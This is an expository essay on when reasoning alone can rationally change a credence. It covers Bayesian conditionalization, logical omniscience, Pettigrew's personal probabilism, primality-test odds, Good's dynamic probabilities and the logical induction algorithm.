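# When It Is Rational to Change Your Mind a Lot by Thinking Alone

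## Changing your mind without new evidence

People often change a belief after thinking about it, without observing anything new. A mathematician who half expected a conjecture to be true finds a proof and becomes certain. A juror goes over the testimony again in her head and stops believing the witness. A language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, can similarly give one answer, write out some working, and end with a different answer. Philosophers and statisticians have a well-developed theory of how observations should change a person's beliefs, but no equally settled theory of how thinking should change them. As usually interpreted, the theory of observation rules out changing a belief by thinking alone.

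### The standard rule

Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that supplies this theory, treats belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Evidence means information that reaches a reasoner from outside, as opposed to what the reasoner works out from what it already has. The rule for responding to evidence is conditionalization: on learning E, the new credence in a hypothesis H is the old credence in H given E. In symbols,

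Cr_new(H) = Cr_old(H and E) / Cr_old(E).

Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, describes the procedure as two main steps. The reasoner first assigns zero credence to every possibility that E excludes. She then scales up her remaining credences by a common factor so they again sum to 1.

Suppose someone has credence 0.2 that a friend is at home, and then sees a light in the window. She thinks the light would be on with probability 0.9 if the friend were home and 0.15 if not. Her credence that he is home and the light is on was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Her credence that the light is on was 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30. Her new credence that he is home is therefore 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6.

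The same calculation is shorter with odds. The odds on a claim are the credence that it is true divided by the credence that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 0.9 / 0.15 = 6. Multiplying the odds by the Bayes factor turns 1 to 4 into 6 to 4, which is again a credence of 0.6. The factor by which the odds change is also a convenient measure of how much someone has changed her mind. Someone who moves from 0.01 to 0.9 has multiplied her odds by 891. To justify this by observation alone, she would need evidence 891 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

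Read literally, conditionalization covers only cases where the reasoner gains new evidence, so it does not rule out changing credences at whim when there is none. Bayesians usually close this gap, as Lin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article explains, by treating "no new evidence" as the limiting case in which the reasoner learns a trivial logical truth. Because a trivial truth excludes no possibility, the scaling factor is 1 and every credence stays the same.

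There is a good reason to want such a prohibition. Jennifer Carr, in *Don't Stop Believing*, imagines a woman whose beliefs change wholesale every minute, so that she thinks she comes from Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. Her credences fit together perfectly at each moment, yet she is plainly doing worse than someone with more stable opinions. Carr uses the term "diachronic evidentialism" for the principle that a person should change her beliefs only by updating on new evidence. This principle rules out the woman's changes of belief, but it seems to rule out the mathematician's as well.

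### Reasoners who have not finished

The prohibition would not disadvantage a reasoner who had already worked everything out, and the standard theory in effect assumes such a reasoner. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and credences over all the possibilities must sum to 1, so a logical truth must have credence 1 from the start. This idealization, in which the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, is called logical omniscience.

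Real reasoners fall far short of this ideal. Mathematicians are very confident of the basic axioms of arithmetic, and those axioms settle whether a large number is prime, so the theory implies that mathematicians should be just as confident about the number. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, points out that they are unsure about many such numbers and are not irrational for it. He adds that an agent who was rational in the idealized sense could not do mathematics at all, because she would already know every theorem. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, traces the difficulty to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates suggests that people learn nothing from deduction because the conclusion was in them all along. Parikh finds that answer unsatisfying.

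The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian theory, gave the problem its best-known form in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). He considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The theory requires her to compute the digit, since its value follows from things she knows, but the computation might cost more than the prize is worth. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and said he suspected a paradox but could not demonstrate one.

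The person in Savage's example is a bounded reasoner, meaning she has limited time, memory and computing power. Her doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what she already knows. If she computes the digit, she undergoes logical learning. Her credence in the right answer may rise from 0.1 to nearly 1, a far larger change than most observations produce.

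She can't simply assign 0.1 to each digit and otherwise keep the ordinary rules. Bloom and Demski show why in *Logical Uncertainty*, using a bet on whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Suppose she gives odd and even a credence of 0.5 each. One of the two is mathematically false, and in classical logic a mathematical falsehood implies anything, including that she will win a billion dollars. She should then value the bet at half a billion dollars or more. This absurd result arises because she must still accept every logical consequence, even though she no longer has to be certain of mathematical truths. Theories that give up logical omniscience have to block the inference somewhere.

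*Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) describes a bounded reasoner by the effort it spends. It separates implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from an agent's information, from the explicit beliefs the agent can act on, and sorts explicit beliefs into levels by how many layers of reasoning by cases they require. For example, a traveller may believe that her train is either late or cancelled, that she will miss her meeting if the train is late, and that she will miss it if the train is cancelled. She has to consider both cases to conclude that she will miss the meeting, so that conclusion is one level up. She reaches it by spending more effort, without receiving new evidence.

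### How a mind can learn from what it already holds

According to Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* (2026), the traveller gained access to a conclusion that was already implicit in what she believed. Schwarz recalls explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. Schwarz says his daughter already knew every one of these steps. Similarly, a chess player who walks into a two-move checkmate already knew how each piece could move.

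Some philosophers explain such failures by supposing that a mind stores its beliefs in separate, unconnected fragments. Schwarz considers this better than models in which the chess player gives some credence to an impossible situation, but still too crude, because the player can often combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on them, and fails only when he needs seven or eight. He thinks success depends on whether a mind can retrieve information in the format the task requires. He offers no detailed model of this and doubts that a simple one exists.

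The psychologist Tania Lombrozo has developed a similar idea from experiments. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), she discusses four ways people learn without new observations, though she allows that there are more. The simplest is reasoning. A driver may know that it is Wednesday and that she must keep out of a certain car park on Wednesdays, but not yet have inferred that she must keep out of it today. Another is analogy. Darwin compared selective breeding with what happens in nature and drew new conclusions about natural selection from facts he already had.

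Explaining something to oneself also helps. In *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life* (2019), Lombrozo describes an experiment in which she and Joseph Williams showed participants eight drawings of robots, four from each of two categories. Body shape correctly classified three of the four robots in each category, while a subtler feature, whether the feet were flat or pointed underneath, classified all eight. Participants who had to explain why each robot might belong to its category found the rule about feet significantly more often than a control group, though both groups saw the same robots and nobody received feedback on their explanations. Lombrozo also reports follow-up work suggesting that the effect is not due to the request for an explanation, which could itself count as evidence because it hints that there is something to find.

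The most striking results come from mental simulation. Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black asked people to imagine a narrow cup and a wide cup of the same height, filled with water to the same level, and to judge which they would have to tilt further before it poured. Only 18.8% correctly chose the narrow cup. When the participants closed their eyes and tilted real cups until the imaginary water would pour, all of them tilted the narrow cup further. Handling a real cup might have given them some information, but in a second experiment, which Lombrozo also reports, people only pictured the movement and still did better than in their explicit judgments.

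Lombrozo explains this with what she calls accessibility conditions. A person can hold the same information in different forms, and each form suits some mental processes and not others. MCMXLIV and 1944 are the same number, but only the second form lets most readers see at a glance that it is even. The participants could use their knowledge of how water behaves in a tilted cup to guide their hands and imagination before they could use it to make a spoken judgment. Thinking puts information the thinker already had into a new form, which they can then reason with, act on or tell someone else.

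A bounded reasoner does better to do this conversion when she needs it than as soon as each fact arrives. Any set of beliefs has endless implications, mistakes spread from one conclusion to the next, and she doesn't know in advance which conclusions she will need. Lombrozo expects the same to hold for artificial systems and gives the example of GPT-4, now an old language model. When a user asked whether 420 is 60% of 700, it answered no, then multiplied 700 by 0.60, got 420, and reversed its answer.

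This resolves the paradox about where the new belief comes from, but not the question of how far to trust it. Valid deduction from true premises cannot lead to a falsehood, but explanation, analogy and simulation can. Lombrozo argues for relying on them because evolution, experience or deliberate design has shaped these processes, so their results should be at least partly accurate. That argument seems right for tilted cups, which people have a lifetime of practice with, but much weaker for subjects where nobody's intuitions have ever been corrected.

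### Where reflection ends and evidence begins

Defining evidence as information from outside clearly separates looking through a telescope from doing long division. Several common experiences are harder to classify.

People can change their minds by remembering something. A man wondering who borrowed his ladder suddenly recalls lending it to his neighbour in May. Carr holds that a person's evidence is all the evidence they have ever received, whether or not they can now recall it. The man therefore had the evidence all along, and remembering restores the beliefs he should have had. Her opponents hold that rationality depends only on what a person can access now, so the recollection changes what he can base his beliefs on. Carr's account fits better with treating remembered facts as old evidence newly put to use.

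The experience of remembering is distinct from the fact remembered. Sakuragi (2024), in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*, describes John Pollock's view that recalling something comes with a distinctive "seeming", which gives a person some justification for the belief. That can matter a good deal, because people tend to keep a belief after forgetting their original grounds for it. Yet Frise, in *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, reports that most researchers now regard memory of events as constructive, meaning that it normally generates new content and does not simply replay a record. He notes that this need not make it inaccurate. Still, a vivid recollection may be partly a product of the thinking that prompted it, so the man with the missing ladder cannot treat his as an unaltered record from May.

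A feeling of certainty about a conclusion is best treated as an instrument reading, with the thinker as the instrument, because she observes the feeling and does not deduce it. Suppose a student's past record shows that she felt certain about 80% of the problems she got right and 20% of those she got wrong. Her feeling then has a Bayes factor of 4, and a friend who cannot follow her reasoning could use it in the same way. If another student feels certain equally often whether she is right or wrong, the factor is 1 and her feeling should not change anyone's credence. So the feeling is indirect evidence, which bears on how reliable the thinking was. A student who has already raised her credence because of the argument should not raise it again by the full factor because the argument left her feeling sure.

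Whether another person's proof gives you new evidence depends on how you read it. Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced just by considering each of its steps. He contrasts this with the Miller–Rabin test, a fast test for prime numbers that repeats a quick calculation with randomly chosen smaller numbers. A prime always passes, while a composite number fails for at least three quarters of the possible choices, so its chance of passing ten independent rounds is below one in a million. The person who ran the test knows that the choices were random, but someone who reads the printed results has to take this on trust, however carefully she checks the arithmetic.

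Don Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, denies that transferability explains why mathematicians altogether reject such tests as proofs. His objection is to that explanation of mathematical practice, and the distinction between checking a proof and trusting its author still holds. A written proof does come from outside the reader, but if she verifies every step, she ends up relying on reasons she could in principle have found alone, and the author has mostly saved her the work of searching for them. To the extent that she skips steps and relies on the author's competence, she is using testimony, which is evidence. Most readers of long proofs check some steps and trust the author on others.

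The same test applies to a language model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working toward an answer. That text goes back into the model as input, just as a user's words do, but it is still reflection because the model produced it only from what it already had. A search result or a remark from the user is evidence.

### Insight and motivated drift

Only some changes of belief made by thinking alone are legitimate. An insight is a change produced by reasoning that tracks the truth. In motivated drift, a preference, a pressure or a starting view sets the direction of the change, rather than what the reasoning shows. Other changes are neither, and come from plain mistakes such as a dropped minus sign.

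Beliefs can drift when someone forgets evidence. Carr describes a man with firm opinions on whether capital punishment deters crime, who learns of a study that counts against them. He unintentionally forgets the study completely and remains as confident as before. His remaining beliefs may fit together perfectly well, so someone would have to know their history to see what went wrong.

People also can't always tell whether their thinking is leading them toward the truth. Lombrozo describes a study in which five-year-olds saw two sick carrots in a picture of a garden. Both had grown in red soil, which could explain both illnesses, but it was also possible that the shade of a tree had made one sick and a broken sprinkler the other. Children who were asked to explain the illness later drew conclusions that fitted the single cause more often than children who had only reported whether the plants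 were healthy. Explaining had led them to prefer the simpler account. That preference brings them closer to the truth if sick plants usually share a cause, but otherwise the evidence doesn't support it, and the children would have felt no difference between the two cases. Lombrozo and her colleagues have found that prompts to explain can impair learning when there is no broad pattern to discover.

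Even rationalization, the invention of flattering reasons after the fact, is not always drift. A child who looks inside his shoes because his parents do may say, when asked why, that he is checking for spiders. That is not why he looks. But as Lombrozo notes, drawing on recent work that defends rationalization, spiders may be why his community has the habit. If so, he has learned something true about the habit by inventing a reason for it.

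There are therefore two separate questions: when a large change of credence is permitted without new evidence, and how the reasoner can tell whether the change was an insight or a drift. She can make a permitted change and still be unable to tell which it was, since both may leave her equally convinced. Outside checks sometimes help, such as computing the digit of pi again on another machine. Bayesians have proposed a more general test, based on whether she could have predicted the direction of the change before she started to think.

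## How a calculation changes a probability

Testing whether a large number is prime shows how thinking can change a credence, because each step of the test has a known effect on the odds. Software that generates encryption keys routinely draws a random odd number of 1,024 binary digits, or just over 300 decimal digits, and tests whether it is prime.

### Ten rounds of a primality test

Near a large number N, about one in ln N whole numbers is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For numbers of this size, ln N is about 710. Leaving out the even numbers doubles the proportion to about one in 355. Someone who knows only the number's length and that it is odd should therefore start with a credence of about 0.28% that it is prime, or odds of 1 to 354.

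She can then run the Miller–Rabin test. In one round of testing 91, for example, she picks a smaller number, raises it to the 45th power (45 is half of 90), divides by 91 and looks at the remainder. If 91 were prime, a theorem of Fermat's would guarantee that the 90th power left a remainder of 1. The 90th power is the square of the 45th, so the 45th power would have to leave a remainder of 1 or 90, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when the divisor is prime. If she picks 2, the remainder is 57, which proves that 91 is composite without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. If she picks 10, the remainder is 90 and 91 passes, as it does for 18 of the 90 possible choices. For some numbers, she also has to check smaller powers in each round, on the same principle.

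A prime always passes, and a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the choices, so each pass multiplies the odds that the number is prime by at least 4. One pass raises the credence from 0.28% to about 1.1%. Five passes bring the odds to 1,024 to 354, a credence of about 74%, and ten bring it to about 99.97%. That leaves a chance of about one in 3,000 that the number is composite. This is much higher than the one-in-a-million chance of a composite number passing ten rounds, because composite numbers were so much more common to begin with.

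These are minimum figures, because most composite numbers of this size fail the test for nearly every choice. A number theorist who knows this can be almost certain that a number is prime after it passes once. She can conclude more from the same result than someone who doesn't know this, because the size of the Bayes factor is itself a mathematical fact that people may know more or less about.

### What the random choices contribute

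The tester's credence changes only when she does the arithmetic, even though a random device picks the number used in each round. Learning that the device picked 10 is no evidence about whether the number under test is prime, because the device picks in the same way for primes and composites. The result of the arithmetic is a mathematical truth about two numbers she already had. A logically omniscient reasoner would know whether the number was prime as soon as she read its digits, and would learn nothing from the rounds. Someone who heard the results without ever seeing the number would treat each pass as ordinary evidence. The tester can see the digits but can't yet tell what follows from them, so for now they are little more use to her than if they were hidden.

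Drawing the choices at random also guarantees the factor of 4 for every composite number. If the tester always used the same few choices, an opponent could construct a composite number that passed for all of them. This is hardly a danger when the number being tested is itself drawn at random.

Calculations with no random choices can also change a credence. Adding up the digits shows whether the number is divisible by 3. No prime of this size is divisible by 3, and neither are about two thirds of odd composites. Finding that the number isn't divisible by 3 therefore multiplies the odds that it is prime by about 1.5, which raises the credence from 0.28% to 0.42%.

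A longer deterministic test establishes whether N is prime by running the Miller–Rabin calculation for every choice up to 2(ln N)², which is about a million choices for a number of this size. Every composite number fails for at least one of them if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. The hypothesis implies that primes are spread out regularly when sorted by the remainder they leave on division by a fixed number (Naru News, *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026 (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and Rubinstein's machine checks of the whole proof found no errors. Other deterministic tests do not depend on the hypothesis.

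Barring computing errors, someone who runs the long test changes their credence from 0.28% to either 0% or 100% without making any random choices. Classifying the random choices in Miller–Rabin as evidence would therefore not explain how arithmetic can change a credence.

### Good's dynamic probabilities

The statistician I. J. Good first called probabilities that change through thinking "evolving" and later "dynamic". He contrasted them with static probabilities, which change only when the evidence does. His 1977 paper *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* applied the idea to chess.

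In chess, both players can see the whole board, and the rules fix where every sequence of moves leads. With perfect play on both sides, each position is already a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A logically omniscient player would give the correct result a credence of 1, but real players and programs have to estimate. A program might look a few moves ahead, find White a pawn up, and put the probability that White has a forced win at 0.6. If it then searches further and finds that Black can sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, it lowers that probability to 0, even though the position on the board is the same.

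The probability that White will actually win a game between two fallible players is a different quantity, because it depends partly on how they will play. Even a complete analysis of the position would leave the result uncertain.

A chess program needs dynamic probabilities, because the static ones are available only when the analysis is complete. But a dynamic probability isn't necessarily reasonable, since a program that lowered its estimate at random would have changing probabilities too.

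### Possibilities nobody has ruled out yet

Ian Hacking proposed some rules in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), which the journal *Philosophy of Science* printed directly after Savage's paper about the digit of pi. Hacking observed that a person can know one claim, know that it implies another, know how to infer the second from the first, and still not know the second because she has never made the inference. He therefore let what is possible for a person depend on what she knows so far, and called this personal possibility.

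*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) builds a fuller theory on this idea. In this theory, a possibility remains open for someone until her observations, reasoning or other mental activity have ruled it out. Some open possibilities will be logically impossible. For example, someone who has never seen the proof that there are infinitely many primes may leave open a possibility in which the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes. Each possibility makes every claim she has a credence in either true or false, but it need not make true everything that follows from the true ones. This blocks the absurd inference that Bloom and Demski described, because a possibility in which the digit of pi is wrong doesn't have to be one in which she wins a billion dollars.

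Pettigrew then reconsiders the two main arguments for logical omniscience. One concerns betting. Suppose a student has credence 0.4 in a sentence A and 0.3 in a sentence C, and hasn't noticed that C is the sentence "A or B". Given her credences, she should gladly pay $3.90 for a ticket worth $10 if A is true, and gladly sell for $3.10 a ticket worth $10 if C is true. These two trades leave her 80 cents down. If A is true then so is C, and the two payouts cancel. If both are false, neither ticket pays. If only C is true, she has to pay out another $10. She therefore loses money in every logically possible case. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

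The other argument is about accuracy, which is commonly measured by the squared distance between a credence and the truth. By this measure, the student would be closer to the truth in all three of those cases if she had credence 0.35 in each sentence.

But the student has not ruled out a fourth case, in which A is true and C is false. In that case she would gain $9.20, and her original credences would be more accurate than the alternative. Pettigrew holds that a choice is irrational if some alternative is better in every case the person has left open, but not merely because someone better informed can see that it is bound to turn out worse. Both arguments then support a weaker rule, which he calls Personal Probabilism. This rule requires that it be possible to assign the open cases weights that add up to 1, so that her credence in each claim equals the total weight of the cases where it is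 true.

In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) worries that rules of this kind require nothing of anyone, since for any claim, there might be somebody who hasn't worked it out. Pettigrew answers that the rules still require each person to respect what she has worked out. He has proved many times while teaching that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so the rules require him to be certain of it, even if a beginner need not be.

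Pettigrew holds that no one can rule out every case in which a claim is false without realising it. He describes a logic student who understands "if ... then" and is about to draw up the four-row truth table for Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The rule she knows for "if ... then" already excludes every case in which the law fails, but Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably be unsure of the law until she has filled in the rows. This commits him to a strict sense of "ruling out", in which knowing a rule doesn't count as ruling out a case until she has applied the rule to it.

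### Updating on a logical fact

Pettigrew illustrates learning with the same three sentences. The table lists every way of making A, B and C true or false. It also shows the weight a student gives each one after learning that C is "A or B", and how the weights change when she learns that A and B are not both true.

| A | B | C | Weight once she knows that C is "A or B" | Weight once she also knows that A and B are not both true |
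|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 2/12 | ruled out |
| true | true | false | ruled out | ruled out |
| true | false | true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| true | false | false | ruled out | ruled out |
| false | true | true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| false | true | false | ruled out | ruled out |
| false | false | true | ruled out | ruled out |
| false | false | false | 3/12 | 3/10 |

While all eight rows are open, the student may have any credences, including a lower credence in C than in A. Learning what C means removes four rows. From then on, her credence in C must be at least as high as each of her credences in A and B, and no higher than their sum. In the table, she has credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C.

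When she discovers that A and B are not both true, she removes the top row and scales up the remaining three weights so that they add up to 1. Her credence in A falls to 1/10, in B to 3/5 and in C to 7/10. Someone who planned to respond in any other way could accept a set of bets, some before the discovery and some after, that together would lose money in every case she had left open.

These are the two steps of conditionalization, applied to the rows of the table. Ordinary conditionalization needs a claim E in which the person already had a credence. Here there is no such claim, because none of A, B and C is true in exactly the three rows that survive. Pettigrew calls the more general rule superconditioning. Adding a new sentence to express what she learned wouldn't always help, because she would first have to learn what that sentence meant, which raises the same difficulty. If she already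 had a credence in the logical fact, such as Peirce's law before her tutor confirmed it, she can conditionalize in the usual way.

The general rule leaves more freedom than the table suggests. Suppose all eight rows are open and someone has credence 1/2 in each sentence. If she gave every row the same weight, learning that C is "A or B" raises her credence in C to 3/4. If she instead put half the weight on the row where all three sentences are true and half on the row where all three are false, her credence in C stays at 1/2. Both responses satisfy the rule, and her original credences in the three sentences don't determine which she should give. Logical induction, an algorithm that revises credences in mathematical claims as proofs arrive, is one attempt to say more about where such credences should come from.

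Pettigrew also does not explain how reasoning rules out a possibility. His theory starts when the student has finished the relevant part of her truth table.

### When ignorance is a fault

A theory that permits logical ignorance could seem to excuse anyone who never bothers to think. Pettigrew's answer, which Hacking had already suggested, relies on a theorem that Good published in 1967. The theorem compares deciding now with learning something first and then deciding. If the learning is free and the person will conditionalize on the result, she can never expect to do worse by learning first, and she expects to do better if some possible result would change her decision. When thinking has a cost, she should do it if

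cost of thinking < expected value of deciding afterwards − expected value of deciding now.

Suppose somebody offers $100 for correctly saying whether the 1,024-bit number is prime. Answering "composite" at once is worth $99.72 on average, so even a conclusive test adds only 28 cents. In Savage's case, a guess at the digit of pi would be worth $10 for the same prize, and computing the digit would add $90. It can therefore be reasonable to skip the test but foolish not to compute the digit. Testing does make sense for software that needs a prime for an encryption key, because a wrong answer can be expensive and a test takes a fraction of a second.

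Pettigrew's standard also varies with the person. He would be irrational to doubt De Morgan's laws, two elementary rules about "and", "or" and "not", because he has derived them many times and could do so again with almost no effort. A first-year student who would struggle with the derivation might not be irrational to doubt them. On this view, any fault lies in failing to think when thinking was worth the trouble. The tester was not at fault for having credence 0.28% before running any rounds.

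The standard is unexpectedly lenient. Several sets of weights may fit a person's credences, and Pettigrew's uncontroversial case for requiring her to think is the one where thinking is worth the effort on all of them. Someone with credence 1/2 in A, B and C could have weights on which learning what C means changes nothing and so is worth nothing. This condition therefore doesn't require her to learn it, however easy that is. The criticism is strongest when she already has a credence in the claim she ought to check, and weaker when she has missed how her claims are related.

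### Omniscience as an ideal

Dogramaci reports that many Bayesians keep the requirement of logical omniscience and say that it concerns an ideally rational person. Smithies (2015) defends this position at length in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*. On his view, ideal rationality requires certainty about every logical truth but not knowledge of every empirical fact.

He borrows an example from David Christensen to show why logic is different. Kelly knows that there is a grizzly bear cub nearby and that being close to one is dangerous, but she doesn't put the two facts together. Cherry also knows that grizzly cubs mean danger, but she doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, yet only Kelly has reasoned badly. Someone who never made a mistake like Kelly's would be logically omniscient, but Cherry could reason perfectly and still not know about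 the cub.

Smithies also imagines a demon that deceives someone. If the demon makes her hallucinate a landscape, she can believe the landscape is there and remain perfectly rational. But if it makes contradictions seem true to her and she accepts them, it has damaged her rationality. He concludes that whether a belief about the world is rational depends on how things seem to the believer, while whether a belief about logic is rational depends on the logical facts. Everyone therefore has a reason to believe a theorem even before anyone has proved it. Proving it lets a person use a reason she already had, so on this account her change of belief corrects a shortcoming.

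One objection is that nobody can be logically omniscient. Smithies replies that an ideal can be worth approaching even if no one can reach it, and that some standards apply regardless of ability. For example, a chef ought to make delicious food even if he can't. The tester fell short of the ideal when she initially gave a prime number only a 0.28% chance of being prime, but she doesn't deserve blame for it, because blame depends on what a person is capable of.

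She also should not try to come closer to the ideal by guessing. Smithies imagines a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that he can do no better than chance at telling them apart. He might by luck become confident of exactly the right ones, and his credences would then match an ideal reasoner's, but he would have reached them by bad reasoning. He should give each a credence of 0.5. A person gets closer to the ideal by reasoning better, and by that standard 0.28% was the right credence for a human tester to have before the first round.

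Pettigrew accepts a version of the ideal for a different reason. A being that could do any amount of reasoning instantly and without effort would have no excuse for logical ignorance, though making observations might still take it effort. His view also explains the grizzly case, because Kelly can put two known facts together with almost no effort and her safety depends on it, so that example can't decide between the two views. The demon's victim is a harder case for Pettigrew. If no amount of thinking would help her see that contradictions are false, his theory gives little basis for criticising her, and many people will share Smithies's judgment that something has gone wrong with her rationality. On the other hand, it is hard to see how a theorem with an astronomically long proof could be a reason that a person already has if she could never find it or use it.

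In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper rejects logical omniscience (certainty about every logical truth) even as an ideal, because it can conflict with proportioning belief to the evidence. He argues that even an infallible reasoner should revise their beliefs about logic when they have strong evidence that those beliefs are irrational, and that refusing to do so would be dogmatic.

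### Degrees of incoherence

The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane keep the standard rules and measure how far a person departs from them. In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), they apply this approach to beliefs about mathematics. If a person's credences are incoherent, someone can arrange a set of bets on which that person is certain to lose money. They measure the degree of incoherence by the size of this sure loss relative to the stakes.

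Suppose the number under test is in fact prime. With a credence of 0.28%, the tester would consider 0.28 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime. If she sells it at that price, she is certain to lose about 99.7 cents, because the ticket is mathematically certain to pay. After the number passes ten tests, she would charge about 99.97 cents and lose only 0.03 cents. Her credences were incoherent at both times, but much less so after the tests, a difference that an all-or-nothing standard would not capture.

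The measure does not show whether she deserves blame for the earlier belief, because it leaves out how much effort was available to her and how well she reasoned. She can even become more incoherent by using a sound test correctly. If the number is composite and happens to pass five rounds, her credence that it is prime rises from 0.28% to 74%, and her sure loss on a $1 ticket rises from about a quarter of a cent to 74 cents. If her credences match the real frequencies, testing reduces the loss on average over all the numbers she might draw, but she cannot tell whether it has reduced the loss for this number without knowing whether the number is prime.

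## Probabilities while the thinking is unfinished

Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi before computing it needs a credence in each of its ten possible values. The natural choice is 0.1 each. Hacking's and Pettigrew's rules don't require this, because they require only that her credences fit the possibilities she has left open, and a credence of 0.9 that the digit is 7 could fit them just as well. A fuller theory would explain why 0.1 is better and how her credence should change during the calculation.

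### Credences as market prices

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues try to supply such a theory by treating credences as prices. They imagine a reasoner who writes down her credences in mathematical sentences every day, while a separate process proves theorems and announces them. A credence of 0.1 that a certain digit is 7 commits her to buying or selling shares at 10 cents each that pay $1 if the digit is 7 and nothing otherwise. P_n(φ) is her credence in the sentence φ on day n, which is also the price of a φ-share that day.

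Her opponents are traders, which are computer programs that look at the prices so far and place orders. Traders own shares in many unsettled claims, so their holdings need a provisional value. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems announced so far. A trader's shares and cash have a definite total value under each labelling. The trader exploits the market if, across all days and labellings, this value never falls below some fixed floor but can rise without limit.

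The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A polynomial-time trader chooses its orders for day n in a number of computing steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A reasoner whose credences meet the criterion is a logical inductor.

A trader can profit without knowing which claims are true. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. The trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, spending $5. Once the process announces "A or B", at least one of A and B is true under every remaining labelling, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

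Garrabrant and colleagues tolerate limited losses, so one loss like this doesn't disqualify the reasoner, although it would under the ordinary Dutch book argument. They also consider only opponents with limited computing power. The reasoner fails their test if such an opponent could keep profiting from her mistakes forever.

### How the algorithm sets the prices

A program that meets the criterion must withstand every efficient trader at once. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this is possible by describing an algorithm that does it.

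The algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and ignoring any program that overruns its limit. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy over its budget. It then merges the copies into one trading firm, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). These weights shrink so fast that the firm can never lose more than $2. Yet if any trader could exploit the market, the firm would exploit it too. Only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps each day's work finite.

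The algorithm then looks for prices that defeat the firm. The firm's orders depend on the day's prices, but the algorithm has to anticipate those orders when it sets the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this circularity by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices, so that no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling as a price crosses 50 cents. If a trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, it must do neither at some price in between.

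Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to all the prices together. It guarantees a set of prices at which the firm buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it can't profit, whatever is true. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, which is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and never more than $1 in total. Since the firm can't exploit these prices, no efficient trader can.

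### What the prices come to reflect

Many properties follow from the criterion alone, whichever algorithm meets it. One is that the credence in each sentence eventually settles down:

P_n(φ) approaches a limit P_∞(φ) as n grows.

If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time without ever risking more than 40. The limiting credences also obey the ordinary laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute.

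A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can check the individual cases. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on be a series of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. Then

P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 as n grows.

For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write, but confirming it may take centuries of running the program. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives this sentence a credence near 1 by day n, long before the run would finish. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying the underpriced shares and waiting for them to pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After confirming enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones he couldn't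 yet prove.

The digits of pi show what happens when there is no such pattern to find. Garrabrant and colleagues pick out positions in pi with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the fourth position is already a number far too long to write out. Let φ_n be the sentence that the digit at the nth of these positions is 7. Suppose that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an endless selection of these sentences in which sevens are more or less common than one in ten. This is an assumption about pi, though a plausible one. Then

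P_n(φ_n) approaches 0.1 as n grows.

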